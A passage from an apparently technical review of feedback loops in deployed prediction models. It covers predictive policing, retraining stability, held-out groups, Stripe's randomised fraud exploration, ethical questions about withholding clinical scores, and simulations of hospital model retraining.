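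They also tested PredPol, a commercial system that assumes each crime raises the risk of more crimes nearby, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. They trained it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents and repeated a simulated year 300 times. The patrol shares varied widely between runs. When the researchers filtered the discovered crimes before PredPol received them, the shares were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct value. The filter changes only PredPol's input, so a police force could apply it without access to the software's code.

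### Objections from real crime data

All of this assumes that discovered and reported crimes follow the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against this assumption and say that their corrections might fail if it is false.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, object that most deployed systems use crimes reported by the public, such as burglary and car theft, rather than arrests or drug crimes that officers discover. They analysed a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received patrol maps from either an algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests roughly doubled in the small areas the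 algorithm picked, but these areas also had more crime.

The objection about the data is strong because reported crimes slow the feedback in the urn model. The trial is much weaker evidence against a feedback loop. The two methods alternated by day in the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected both. The trial also compared the algorithm with human analysts, who may have had their own biases. Several researchers on the 2015 study that first reported the trial had a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*.

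Reported crime can be biased too. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe earlier work on Bogotá in which algorithms predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims rarely reported crimes, regardless of how much crime there was. They also ran their own simulations of PredPol and two versions of ordinary hot-spot policing on Baltimore's crime records for 300 simulated days. In four of their eight scenarios, the algorithms learned only from new crimes that patrols detected, and in the other four they also received a random 40% of crimes to represent those that residents report.

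Patrols became more unevenly spread between neighbourhoods under PredPol in all eight scenarios. The same happened in six scenarios with hot-spot maps based on the past month, and in three with maps based on a longer history. PredPol's patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but towards white ones in most scenarios when it used records of all crimes. The bias sometimes shrank for a while as crime moved around the city, which cannot happen in the urn model because its crime rates are fixed. On average, PredPol was fairer and more accurate than the hot-spot methods, although its bias generally grew faster.

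Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes and assumed that patrols deter nobody. Deterrence would counteract the loop by reducing crime where officers go. The evidence for deterrence is mixed. Brantingham and colleagues report that, at average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% when police used the algorithm's maps, but R Street describes a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no meaningful drop in property crime.

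### Why one loop settles and another runs away

Hardt proves that retraining can find a weak signal under strong feedback, while Ensign and colleagues prove that a tiny difference can grow until it dominates completely. Both results are correct, and they differ mainly because Hardt's model learns averages and Ensign's urn model learns totals. A platform that shows a video ten times as often gets ten times as many records of it, but this alone does not change the average watch time. Sending ten times as many patrols to an area also produces ten times as many recorded crimes, but the urn model counts all of them as evidence that the area is more dangerous. The correction removes this error by, in effect, dividing the recorded crimes by the number of patrols.

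The urn is also an extreme case of Hardt's recursion. An area without patrols adds no records, so the stable signal is zero and all the data come from feedback. The feedback is stronger in the area with more crime because each patrol there finds more crime. Reports from residents add a stable signal, which stops the runaway. But the feedback remains unequal, so the patrols still settle at the wrong share.

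Hardt's results also require every kind of case to keep appearing in the data. If a lender always rejects one kind of applicant, neither regularization nor further retraining can show whether those applicants would have repaid.

An auditor can therefore expect amplification where the model controls which cases anyone observes, and should ask whether the training data contain totals or rates. The stability result is more relevant where outcomes have a source independent of the model and every kind of case stays visible. Hardt argues that if display ranking determines 90% of clicks and item quality 10%, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. That is plausible for items that benefit equally from a good position, but convergence is slow. With $b = 0.9$ and no penalty, closing nine-tenths of the gap to the stable point takes 22 rounds, and the items' quality or popularity may well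 have changed by then.

### Measuring feedback with a margin of error

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, tackle the sampling errors that Hardt's formula leaves out. An error in one model does more than make that model inaccurate. It changes the data that people generate while using the model, and so carries into the next one. For a model with a single parameter, the variance $V$ of the estimate follows

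$$V_{t+1} = r^2 V_t + \sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance from the newest sample and $r$ is the fraction of a small change in the current model that carries over into the next. In Hardt's recursion, $r = b/(1+d)$. If $r$ is 0.57, the inherited errors eventually raise the variance by about half, so confidence intervals need to be 22% wider. If $r$ is 0.13, the intervals need to be less than 1% wider.

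Gao and colleagues measure $r$ by making small deliberate changes to the deployed model and comparing the resulting data. For some randomly chosen visitors, the platform could place a video as if its prediction were higher, while treating everyone else as usual. If the prediction is 4 minutes higher and these visitors watch for 2 minutes longer, $b$ is 0.5. A school holiday would affect both groups, so it would largely cancel out of this comparison, but not out of a comparison between one retraining and the next.

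A larger change to the prediction gives a more precise estimate of $b$, but visitors may react differently to it than to the small differences between successive model versions. Suppose that watch times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes and each group has 2,000 visitors. Raising the prediction by 1 minute would give a 95% interval for $b$ of roughly −0.1 to 1.1, which is almost useless. Raising it by 4 minutes would narrow the interval to between 0.35 and 0.65.

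Gao and colleagues tested their intervals in simulations where they could calculate the true stable point. One simulated a lending market in which high interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers, with weak and strong versions of the feedback. Another was based on student data, and in it students were more likely to get extra support if a model predicted that they would do badly. The last used a router that chose between a fast and a slow mode of a small language model, and learned from whichever mode had produced the best of five answers. The intervals were meant to contain the stable point at least 95% of the time, and the table shows how often they did.

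| Setting | Carry-over $r$ | Model fitted once | Repeated retraining, newest sample's error only | Repeated retraining, inherited error included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak feedback | 0.008 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Student support | 0.13 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Language-model router | 0.07 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

An operator who fits a model once and reports an ordinary confidence interval can therefore be badly wrong about where retraining will lead, even when the feedback is fairly weak. The inherited errors mattered much less, except in the lending market with strong feedback. All four settings included a penalty on large parameters, which reduces $r$, so the low values are not evidence that feedback is usually weak in practice.

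The method needs a separate batch of data for each parameter the operator varies, unless the operator already knows how the data respond to the model. The models in these tests had between one and five parameters, while a large neural network has millions. The theory also assumes that the response stays the same from round to round and that it is smooth, which rules out the hospital's fixed alarm threshold. Even when these assumptions hold, the interval is for the stable point, so in the video example it would close in on 20 minutes and exclude the signal of 10.

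Operators can also look for feedback before deployment. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a randomised test, modelled on clinical trials, of whether predictions would change yes-or-no outcomes. The operator runs the test while still collecting labels for the training data. A positive result would give the operator reason to plan for feedback from the start, although people may react differently after a year with the finished model.

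## Keeping some data free of the model's influence

An operator who has measured the feedback knows roughly how much it has changed the records, but still needs some records of what happens without the model. The five main ways to get them, roughly from strongest to weakest, are to withhold the model's output from a random group, randomise only borderline decisions, randomise a small share of all decisions, introduce the model at different times in different places, and measure the outcome in a way the model cannot affect.

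### A random held-out group

A held-out group is a set of randomly chosen cases in which the operator withholds the model's output or does not act on it. (Engineers also use "held-out" for data they keep back from training to test a model, but those cases may all be exposed records.) Because the group is chosen at random, its members resemble everyone else on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Their outcomes show what would happen to the whole population without the model, and nobody has to work out why staff treated some patients and not others.

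*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. A risk score called ASPRE helps doctors decide which women should take aspirin to prevent it. Under the proposal, some women chosen at random would get no score, and their doctors would follow the usual guidelines. The hospital would then fit the next version of the score using only those women's data.

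Women who received a score but no aspirin are no substitute, because doctors mostly leave it out when a woman's risk looks low.

Doctors can still prescribe aspirin to women in the held-out group, so the group's outcomes show the risk under ordinary care, not the risk without aspirin. By contrast, if an operator lets through a payment that a fraud filter would have blocked, the result shows directly whether the payment was fraudulent.

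Withholding the model's output from a group of patients also doesn't remove the effects of its earlier outputs. A held-out patient's file may list treatments that the model prompted last year, and the new model will use them as inputs. Keeping the same patients in the group for years reduces this problem, but any harm from going without the model then falls entirely on those patients.

### How many cases it takes

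Suppose the operator wants to estimate an event rate $p$ of about 10% to within a margin $m$ of 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of cases needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.02^2} \approx 864$$

The number of cases that must be kept free of the model's influence depends very little on the size of the system, so small systems have to set aside a much larger share of their cases.

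| System | Cases a year | Share held out |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital's readmission model | 2,000 | 43% |
| A group of ten such hospitals | 20,000 | 4.3% |
| A national lender | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |

A single hospital that held out 10% of its patients would need more than four years to reach 864, and by then the early cases would be out of date. It would do better to pool its held-out patients with those of similar hospitals.

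Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of cases needed to about 3,460. At the original 2-point margin, an operator who wants a separate estimate for each of five patient groups needs 864 cases in each. Each estimate is still only an average. A sample of 864 cases includes about 86 events, enough to show that a model's predictions are too low overall but usually too few to retrain a model with dozens of inputs.

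### The best size for retraining

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues chose the size by weighing the harm to people in the group against the benefit of a better model for everyone else. If $N$ people will pass through the system and $n$ of them are held out, the total cost is

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

Here $k_1$ is the average cost for a person without a score, and $k_2(n)$ is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on $n$ held-out cases. A larger group exposes more people to the first cost but lowers the second. If the harm from the model's errors shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so that $k_2(n) = c + a/n$, the total is lowest at

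$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{aN}{k_1 - c}}$$

The group should be larger if the model needs a lot of data (a high $a$), and smaller if going without a good score does a lot of harm (a high $k_1 - c$). It should grow with the square root of the population, so a system that serves 100 times as many people needs a group only ten times as large.

For pre-eclampsia, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year, a new score every five years, and aspirin for the 10% of women at highest risk. Counting each case as one unit of cost, they estimated a best group size of 10,271 women out of 400,000, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,103 to 12,438. With a group of that size, they expected 8,172 cases over the five years. A second estimation method gave 13,313 women and 8,164 cases, so the exact size hardly matters in this range. They advise choosing a group that is slightly too large,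 because one that is too small produces a poor score for everyone.

Their figures also imply that the 10,271 held-out women would have roughly 17 to 32 more cases of pre-eclampsia than if they had received the score. This assumes that between 2.2% and 2.35% of women would develop the condition without it. Using no score at all would mean at least 600 more cases across the population. These numbers are only as reliable as the estimate of how fast the score improves with more data, which came from synthetic records because the real ones were not available.

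The researchers also proved that the extra loss from never updating, or from retraining on exposed records, grows at least in proportion to the population. With a held-out group, it can grow as slowly as $N^{2/3}$ if updates become more frequent as the population grows. The proof assumes that risks drift gradually and that a more accurate score leads to better outcomes.

The method holds people out late in each period, just before retraining, so that the data are fresh. An operator who also wants to check the current model between updates would need to hold out a smaller group all the time.

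### Staff who learn, people who talk and other models

A held-out group stays clean only if the model cannot influence it indirectly. Suppose 100 held-out patients each have a 60% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. If staff have learned from past alarms to recognise such patients and treat 40 of them unprompted, 48 will deteriorate instead of 60. The hospital will then estimate the risk at 48%, just below its 50% alarm threshold, and switch off the alarm for these patients even though their risk without treatment is still 60%.

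Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because a lasting change in how staff work becomes part of ordinary care. That is reasonable if staff keep the habit without the alarm. If they gradually lose it, the estimate of 48% will be too low.

One remedy is to assign each doctor only held-out patients or only scored patients. Patients can also influence each other. *Design of a randomized controlled trial to assess the comparative effectiveness* (2013) describes a trial of reminders for bowel-cancer screening that randomised whole households, because contacting one member would probably affect the others.

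Randomising groups requires a larger sample, since patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by $1 + (g-1)\rho$, where $g$ is the number of patients per doctor and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, the required sample rises from 864 cases to about 1,685.

A second model can also influence the held-out group. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda from Booking.com, gives the example of a web shop with one fraud model at login and another at payment. Updating the login model changes which fraudsters it catches, and therefore the mix of people who reach the payment stage. Letting some payments through at random would show what happens without the payment model, but only while the login model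 stayed the same. To remove the influence of both, the shop would have to hold the same customers out of both models, which would let more fraud through.

### Randomising near the threshold

Holding people out does the most harm when the model is confident and right. An operator can avoid much of that harm by randomising only the decisions that could reasonably go either way. A hospital with a 50% alarm threshold could randomly choose whether to raise the alarm for patients who score between 45% and 55%, and follow the model for everyone else. Comparing the patients in this band who got an alarm with those who didn't would show how much the alarm helps such patients and what happens to them without it.

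The result applies only to that band. In the earlier example of 100 flagged patients, the two models' scores were 60% and 36%, so the hospital would never have tossed the coin for these patients, and the alarm would have kept switching off and on.

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023), which describes Stanford's software for running models in hospitals, mentions regression discontinuity, a related method that needs no random assignment. This method compares patients just above the alarm threshold with those just below it, who should be nearly identical apart from the alarm. The comparison fails if people can push a score over the threshold. For example, a nurse who is worried about a patient at 49%, just below the threshold, might record one more symptom to trigger the alarm. The patients just above the threshold would then include more of those whom nurses were worried about.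 Random assignment within the band prevents this, as long as nobody can repeat the assignment.

### Exploration with recorded probabilities

An operator can instead randomise a small share of decisions across the whole range of scores and log the probability with which each decision was chosen. This covers more kinds of case than a narrow band does, and the operator can randomise less often where mistakes would do more harm.

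The payments company Stripe used this method for its fraud filter. Manapat's 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes a model that performed well in its first year. When Stripe trained a new version a year later, in the same way and with the same amount of data, it did much worse. The first model had been blocking the most obvious fraud, so the second had little of it to learn from.

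Stripe's remedy was to let through a small random share of the payments its filter would have blocked. Manapat explains it with invented numbers. Out of a million payments, the filter allows 900,000, and 10,000 of these turn out to be fraudulent. It would block the other 100,000, but lets 5% of them through at random, and 4,000 of those 5,000 are fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 marked for blocking, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. The filter therefore catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Without the random 5%, the only frauds in the next model's training data would be the 10,000 that the filter had missed.

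Letting 4,000 frauds through is expensive, so Stripe varied the probability of allowing a payment with its score. It allowed a larger share of payments just above the threshold, where the filter was least certain, and as few as one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at the top of the scale. Manapat compares this to a risk team setting a monthly budget for deliberate fraud losses. This saved money but made the estimates less stable, because a single payment let through with a probability of one in 10,000 counted as 10,000 payments. Stripe's accuracy figures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window.

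Fraudsters also retry a declined card several times, so individual payments are not independent. Manapat recommends allowing or blocking a customer's whole checkout session. Tax and colleagues suggest more selective exploration, favouring payments that would cost little if fraudulent or for which the model's prediction is especially uncertain.

The method is hard for small businesses when the events are rare. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000 and reports that the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. A million payments would therefore include about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 mistaken blocks. The filter would block at most about 2,000 payments, and a 5% sample of those would contain at most about 100. If about half of all blocks are mistakes, estimating that share to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 sampled payments, so the company would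 have to process at least 24 million payments.

Stripe adapted its method from work on ranking advertisements, where people can click only on the ads they see. Recommenders have the same problem. The MSN homepage, as described earlier, chose a story at random a third of the time. With ten stories, about 30% of visitors would not see the top-ranked one. If the top story attracted clicks from 10% of visitors and the others from 6%, MSN would lose about 12 of every 100 clicks, but it would get a fair estimate of every story's appeal to its current readers. However, what the site showed those readers last month may have partly shaped their tastes, and they may click on a story because a friend who saw it in the ordinary ranking mentioned it.

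Operators can also randomise the same person repeatedly. *Prediction without intervention* (2026), which discusses models that predict missed medical appointments, argues that an ordinary trial with a fixed protocol suits such a system poorly because the system keeps reassigning help. The article favours micro-randomised trials, which make a new random choice at each decision, such as whether to phone a patient before an appointment. A call before one appointment may affect attendance at the next, so the analyst has to allow for earlier calls.

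Randomisation also leaves fewer records of whichever action is more common. In Feng and colleagues' simulated readmission model, randomising follow-up appointments helped to detect a change in risk sooner among patients who got an appointment, but delayed detection among those who did not, because there were now fewer of them.

### Staggered rollout

Hospitals rarely have enough trainers to introduce a model everywhere at once, so the wards still waiting for it can provide data free of its influence at little extra cost. Suppose a hospital has four wards with 500 patients each per quarter, and adds the model to one more randomly chosen ward at the start of each quarter. The wards without the model treat 1,500 patients in the first quarter, 1,000 in the second and 500 in the third. Comparing wards with and without the model in the same quarter largely removes the seasonal differences that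 would affect a comparison of one ward before and after launch.

But with only four wards, if an excellent new consultant joins one of them, the model may get the credit for the consultant's work. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising intensive-care units, hospitals or teams to use a model or go without it. Randomising more of them would make such coincidences matter less. Nurses who move between wards can also bring habits they picked up from the model to wards that have not started using it.

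A rollout gives the hospital clean data from only 3,000 patients, because every ward has the model by the fourth quarter. Staggering later updates lets the hospital compare the new version with the old one, but it produces no more clean data, because every ward is using one version or the other. To keep collecting clean data, the hospital would have to leave one ward out or take wards off the model in turn.

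### A measurement outside the loop

When the model mainly changes what people record, the operator can measure the outcome independently, as the random infection surveys did during the pandemic. For a readmission model, doctors who have not seen the scores could review a random sample of cases and judge whether each patient needed to return to hospital. Reviewing 864 cases at 20 minutes each would take 288 hours. The reviewers would also need the original test results, because colleagues who saw the scores may have written the notes.

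Even a perfect reference measurement cannot count the events that staff prevented because of the model, so it works best alongside a held-out group, where it can show whether staff record outcomes the same way with and without the model.

### Why a silent test does not give clean outcomes

In a silent test, a new model makes predictions on live cases but nobody sees them. Corbin and colleagues ran 12 models this way at Stanford in early 2023. Each ran whenever a clinician ordered a particular laboratory test, and predicted whether the result would be abnormal. The computing cost less than $300 over five weeks. All 12 distinguished normal from abnormal results less well than they had on past records. Corbin and colleagues suggest that conditions had changed, or that some of the data in the research database were missing or in a different form when the models ran live.

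A silent test is therefore a good way to find technical faults without the new model influencing the outcomes. But if an older model is live, it still influences them. For the 100 flagged patients, a new model that correctly put their risk without the alarm at 60% would look far too pessimistic in a silent test, because only 36 deteriorate while the old alarm is running. A model trained on the contaminated records would predict 36% and look exactly right, so the hospital would choose it and these patients would lose the alarm.

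The same problem affects any test on recent records. Manapat points out that the old filter's blocking distorts the data used to check a new fraud model as well as to train it. The solution is to compare the old and new models by running both silently on held-out cases. With logged exploration, an operator can test any number of candidate models on the same cases, while an ordinary live trial can test only the models deployed in it.

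### Is it ethical to withhold a model from patients?

If a score helps, withholding it from patients at random seems to sacrifice them for the benefit of future patients, when a doctor's first duty is to current ones. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse, because an outdated or contaminated score harms everyone who receives it, while a held-out group limits the harm to a few. They accept that a held-out group can't be used where it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without the score.

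Their reply is a strong argument about patients as a whole, but it offers little to the woman who develops pre-eclampsia because she was in the held-out group. It also assumes there is no other way to estimate what the risk would be without the model. If a hospital records treatments and the reasons for them in detail, statistical correction may recover part of that estimate without a held-out group.

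Another reply is to randomise only where experts are undecided about which option is better, a condition called equipoise. Corbin and colleagues consider randomised designs appropriate under this condition. A good trial result can end the uncertainty about a model, but it may return as the model ages and nobody knows whether it still helps. Experts may also disagree about patients near the threshold even when they agree about the rest. In the ECMO example, a hospital could randomise treatment among patients whose predicted chance of survival is close to 10%, and so learn whether patients it now turns away could be saved. This approach gives no clean data on patients whom every expert would treat.

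A hospital can also randomise whether doctors see the score and leave the treatment decision to them. DEPLOYR supports this, and *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* (2019) describes a trial that randomised which clinicians received computer advice when they ordered scans. Nobody in such a trial has to withhold a treatment they think a patient needs.

This comparison is much weaker, because many doctors would make the same decision with or without the score. Suppose that showing the score raises the share of patients treated from 50% to 70%, and that treatment cuts their risk from 60% to 30%. The event rate then falls from 45% to 39%, a difference of 6 points, while the effect of treatment itself is 30 points. If the score affects patients only through treatment, dividing the 6 points by the 20% of patients whose treatment changed gives the 30-point effect. But detecting a difference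 one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many patients.

Asking patients for consent can also contaminate the group. The bowel-cancer screening trial did not ask, since doing so would have told patients in the usual-care group that they were due for a test. The imaging trial's ethics board also waived patients' consent, because the risk was minimal, but clinicians had three weeks to opt out. *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research* (2015) defends such arrangements because patients and staff have a duty to help health care improve, and because hospitals already do routine blood tests without formal consent. It reserves formal consent for procedures with higher stakes. A hospital would have a much weaker case for withholding a sepsis alarm without consent, because the risk would be hard to treat as minimal when a patient could die if staff missed the warning.

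## Correcting records the model has changed: evidence from hospitals

A hospital without a held-out group can retrain its model only on exposed records. Researchers have simulated this retraining, mostly with intensive-care data, and a team in Toronto has estimated its effect on a model their hospital uses. A hospital can also try to correct the records before retraining, but every correction depends on assumptions that the hospital can't confirm from the records.

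### Retraining an intensive-care model

Vaid and colleagues, who showed how a kidney-injury model could damage the training data of a later one, also simulated a single model that a hospital keeps retraining. Their simulations used 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They split the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model on the first to predict death, and simulated its use in the second. They changed a fixed share of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if the warning had saved the patient, and called this share the effective intervention rate. Among survivors whom the model had rated as safe, they changed 1% of the records to deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a low score. Then they retrained the model and moved on to the next period.

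They set the alarm threshold so that the model would catch 90% of deaths, and measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it correctly raises no alarm. With an effective intervention rate of only 5%, one retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, which raised false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the published range as a 9% to 39% loss of specificity after one retraining. These percentages are relative to the original specificity, so the drop from 0.44 to 0.27 counts as 39%, although it is 17 percentage points.

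The 39% loss is not typical. It was measured at the lowest intervention rate in the simulation, although more intervention should do more damage, and in a period when even the uncontaminated model did unusually badly. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 with no intervention, 0.48 at an intervention rate of 5% and 0.41 at 50%, so the relative losses were 20% and 31%.

The harm done by a 5% rate is still surprising, because it changes so few records. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model catches 90 of them. A 5% rate changes only four or five of those 90 records. With a specificity of 0.60, the model would rate as safe 540 of the 900 patients who would survive, and the simulated neglect changes about five of their records. Those five may do more damage, because they are deaths among patients who looked healthy. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining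 impairs a model even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as one would expect when averted deaths count as survivals.

The damage was smaller when a new model for predicting death followed an older one for kidney injury. At a 5% rate, the older model changed 18 of the 404 deaths linked to a kidney injury, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. At 50%, it changed 185 deaths and specificity fell to 0.54.

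In a third simulation, both models ran at once, and acting on one model's prediction made the other's outdated. If doctors acted on 10% of correct alarms, 259 of 23,053 predictions became invalid, and if they acted on 75%, 12,803 did. Nobody retrained either model, so the harm came from outdated predictions, not contaminated records.

### When false alarms come true

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) also used the Boston records to simulate the opposite loop. In its hypothetical example, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies. The wrong prediction then enters the records as a correct one.

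The researchers used about 31,000 intensive-care stays and set the threshold so that 20% of survivors would get a false alarm. When clinicians followed every prediction, the false-alarm rate kept rising as the model was updated on the new records. The model's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't, hardly changed. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and retraining had raised the scores without much changing their order. The researchers also tried resetting the threshold after every update to bring the false-alarm rate back to 20%. But they had to measure that rate partly on records that already counted false alarms as deaths, so the true rate still rose.

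Clinicians who sometimes relied on their own judgement slowed the rise considerably. The researchers also tried letting clinicians' trust fall as the model's false alarms increased, which helped with one type of model but not another.

In a follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues looked for choices that make a model more resistant to this feedback. At a 20% false-alarm rate, large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models because they can fit the false labels more closely. Regularization slowed the decline. The alarm threshold with the best initial score on F1, a common accuracy measure, gave false alarms to 19% of survivors, but a threshold that gave them to 9% produced a better model in the long run.

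Both studies cover only false alarms that come true. Adam and colleagues say that when a correct alarm prevents the outcome, the problem is different and needs different methods.

### A smaller loss in Toronto

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to warn staff that a patient on a medical ward may deteriorate. To help decide whether to retrain it, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*). Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with the other 34. An alert that a clinician expected or disagreed with probably changed little about the patient's care.

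The team then simulated retraining with different chances that an alert saves the patient. The simulation closest to what they had seen on the wards used a 10% chance and a model that catches 70% of the patients who would deteriorate. They concluded that each retraining of CHARTwatch would lower its AUC by less than 2%, but that the losses would add up. Five retrainings could therefore lower it by almost 10%.

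This is the best evidence so far on the size of the problem in a working hospital, but the loss is simulated, using settings taken from the wards. The 10% also depends on judging what would have happened without each alert, which no chart records. Even if those judgements were perfect and all 100 alerts counted, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way.

### Why the losses differ

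Much of the difference between these studies comes from how many records the model changes. The table applies their settings to 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would have the outcome under ordinary care.

| Simulation | How the model changes records | Records changed |
|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues, full trust | 20% of 900 survivors become deaths | 180 |
| Vaid and colleagues, 50% rate | Half of 90 correct alarms avert a death, plus neglect | About 50 |
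| Vaid and colleagues, 5% rate | 5% of 90 correct alarms avert a death, plus neglect | About 10 |
| CHARTwatch, 50% chance | Half of 70 correct alarms avert the outcome | 35 |
| CHARTwatch, 10% chance | 10% of 70 correct alarms avert the outcome | 7 |

In the first row, the hospital would record 280 deaths, 180 of which began as false alarms, so a model trained on those records gets worse.

The number of records changed is the number of outcomes, times the share of them the model catches (its recall), times the chance that an alarm averts the outcome. Recall therefore matters as much as the alarms' effectiveness, and a model with higher recall contaminates its own data faster. If alarms avert 35% of the outcomes the model catches, a model with 25% recall changes about 9 records for every 100 outcomes, and one with 75% recall changes about 26.

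But the table doesn't explain why CHARTwatch lost so little and Vaid and colleagues' model so much, since their lowest rate changes only about ten records for every seven that CHARTwatch changes. The choice of measure explains part of the difference. In the retraining that reduced specificity by 39%, AUC fell by 9.5%, which is still several times the Toronto figure. The simulated neglect, the unusual first period and the differences between intensive care and ordinary wards may account for the rest, but nobody has run both models under the same conditions.

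Retraining frequency matters mainly when the hospital leaves old records out of training. Adam and colleagues (2022) compared frequent small updates with rarer large ones. Frequency made no significant difference when they kept all the earlier data, but frequent updates did much more harm when they trained only on a sliding window of recent records. Old records dilute the changed ones. If a hospital adds 2,000 exposed records to 10,000 from before deployment, 17% of its training set is exposed, compared with 100% if it uses only the latest 2,000.

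### Models that look accurate because they do harm

Tracking a model's accuracy may not reveal a harmful loop, as the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues shows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises the number who survive six months from 20 to 40 in the fast-growing group, but makes no difference in the slow-growing group, where 60 survive. The hospital used to treat everyone, but now treats only the patients its model predicts will live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the groups has widened.

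Van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that harmful models of this kind sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC, without extreme treatment effects. They also worked out what a change in AUC means in each of four situations.

| Before the model | With the model, staff treat | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | High-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Everybody treated | High-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
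| Nobody treated | Patients with a good outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everybody treated | Patients with a good outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |

A fall in AUC is therefore a good sign when a new alarm prompts an effective treatment, but a bad sign when hospitals use a model to withdraw treatment from low-risk patients. The proofs assume that the model divides patients into two groups and that doctors previously treated either all patients or none. Few hospitals meet these assumptions, so the table is more useful as a warning against interpreting AUC on its own than as a test.

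If the model were retrained on the radiotherapy records, it would predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would have even more reason to refuse them treatment.

### Corrections compared on a hundred patients

The example of 100 flagged patients is a convenient test for corrections because their risk without treatment is known to be 60%. Staff treat 80 of them, and treatment halves the risk. The table gives the risk that each method would estimate from the resulting records. In the last column, staff treat the sickest patients for reasons that nobody records, so 54 of the 60 who would deteriorate without treatment are among the 80 treated.

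| What the hospital does | Estimate if staff ignore risk | Estimate if staff treat the sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains or recalibrates on all 100 records | 36% | 33% |
| Drops flagged patients who stayed well | 100% | 100% |
| Drops treated patients | 60% | 30% |
| Weights the untreated patients | 60% | 30% |
| Makes treatment an input and predicts the untreated outcome | 60% | 30% |

### Dropping records

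The simplest correction is to leave out the records that the model may have changed, but which records those are depends on the kind of loop. In a self-negating loop, they are the flagged patients who stayed well, and in a self-fulfilling loop, they are the flagged patients who died.

CHARTwatch is meant to prevent deterioration, and Colacci and colleagues tested retraining it without the flagged patients who did not deteriorate. They report that this may reduce the loss from retraining, but it also adds a serious bias. In the example, it removes 64 patients, of whom only 24 stayed well because of treatment and 40 would have stayed well anyway. The remaining 36 all deteriorated, so a model trained on them learns that such patients always deteriorate. Adding the original 100 records from before deployment lowers the estimate to 71%, which is still too high, and every later batch would raise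 it again. AUC could miss this error because it measures only whether the model ranks patients in the right order.

Removing all flagged patients, whatever happened to them, avoids that bias. In both studies by Adam and colleagues, it was the best correction they tried, and in the first it came closest to an ideal method that removed exactly the records the model had changed. However, they point out that removing flagged patients improved AUC on these data even with no feedback loop, so part of the gain did not come from correcting contamination. The method also depends on the old records still describing high-risk patients correctly. If a better drug came into general use, the model could not learn its effect on high-risk patients, because their recent records would have been removed.

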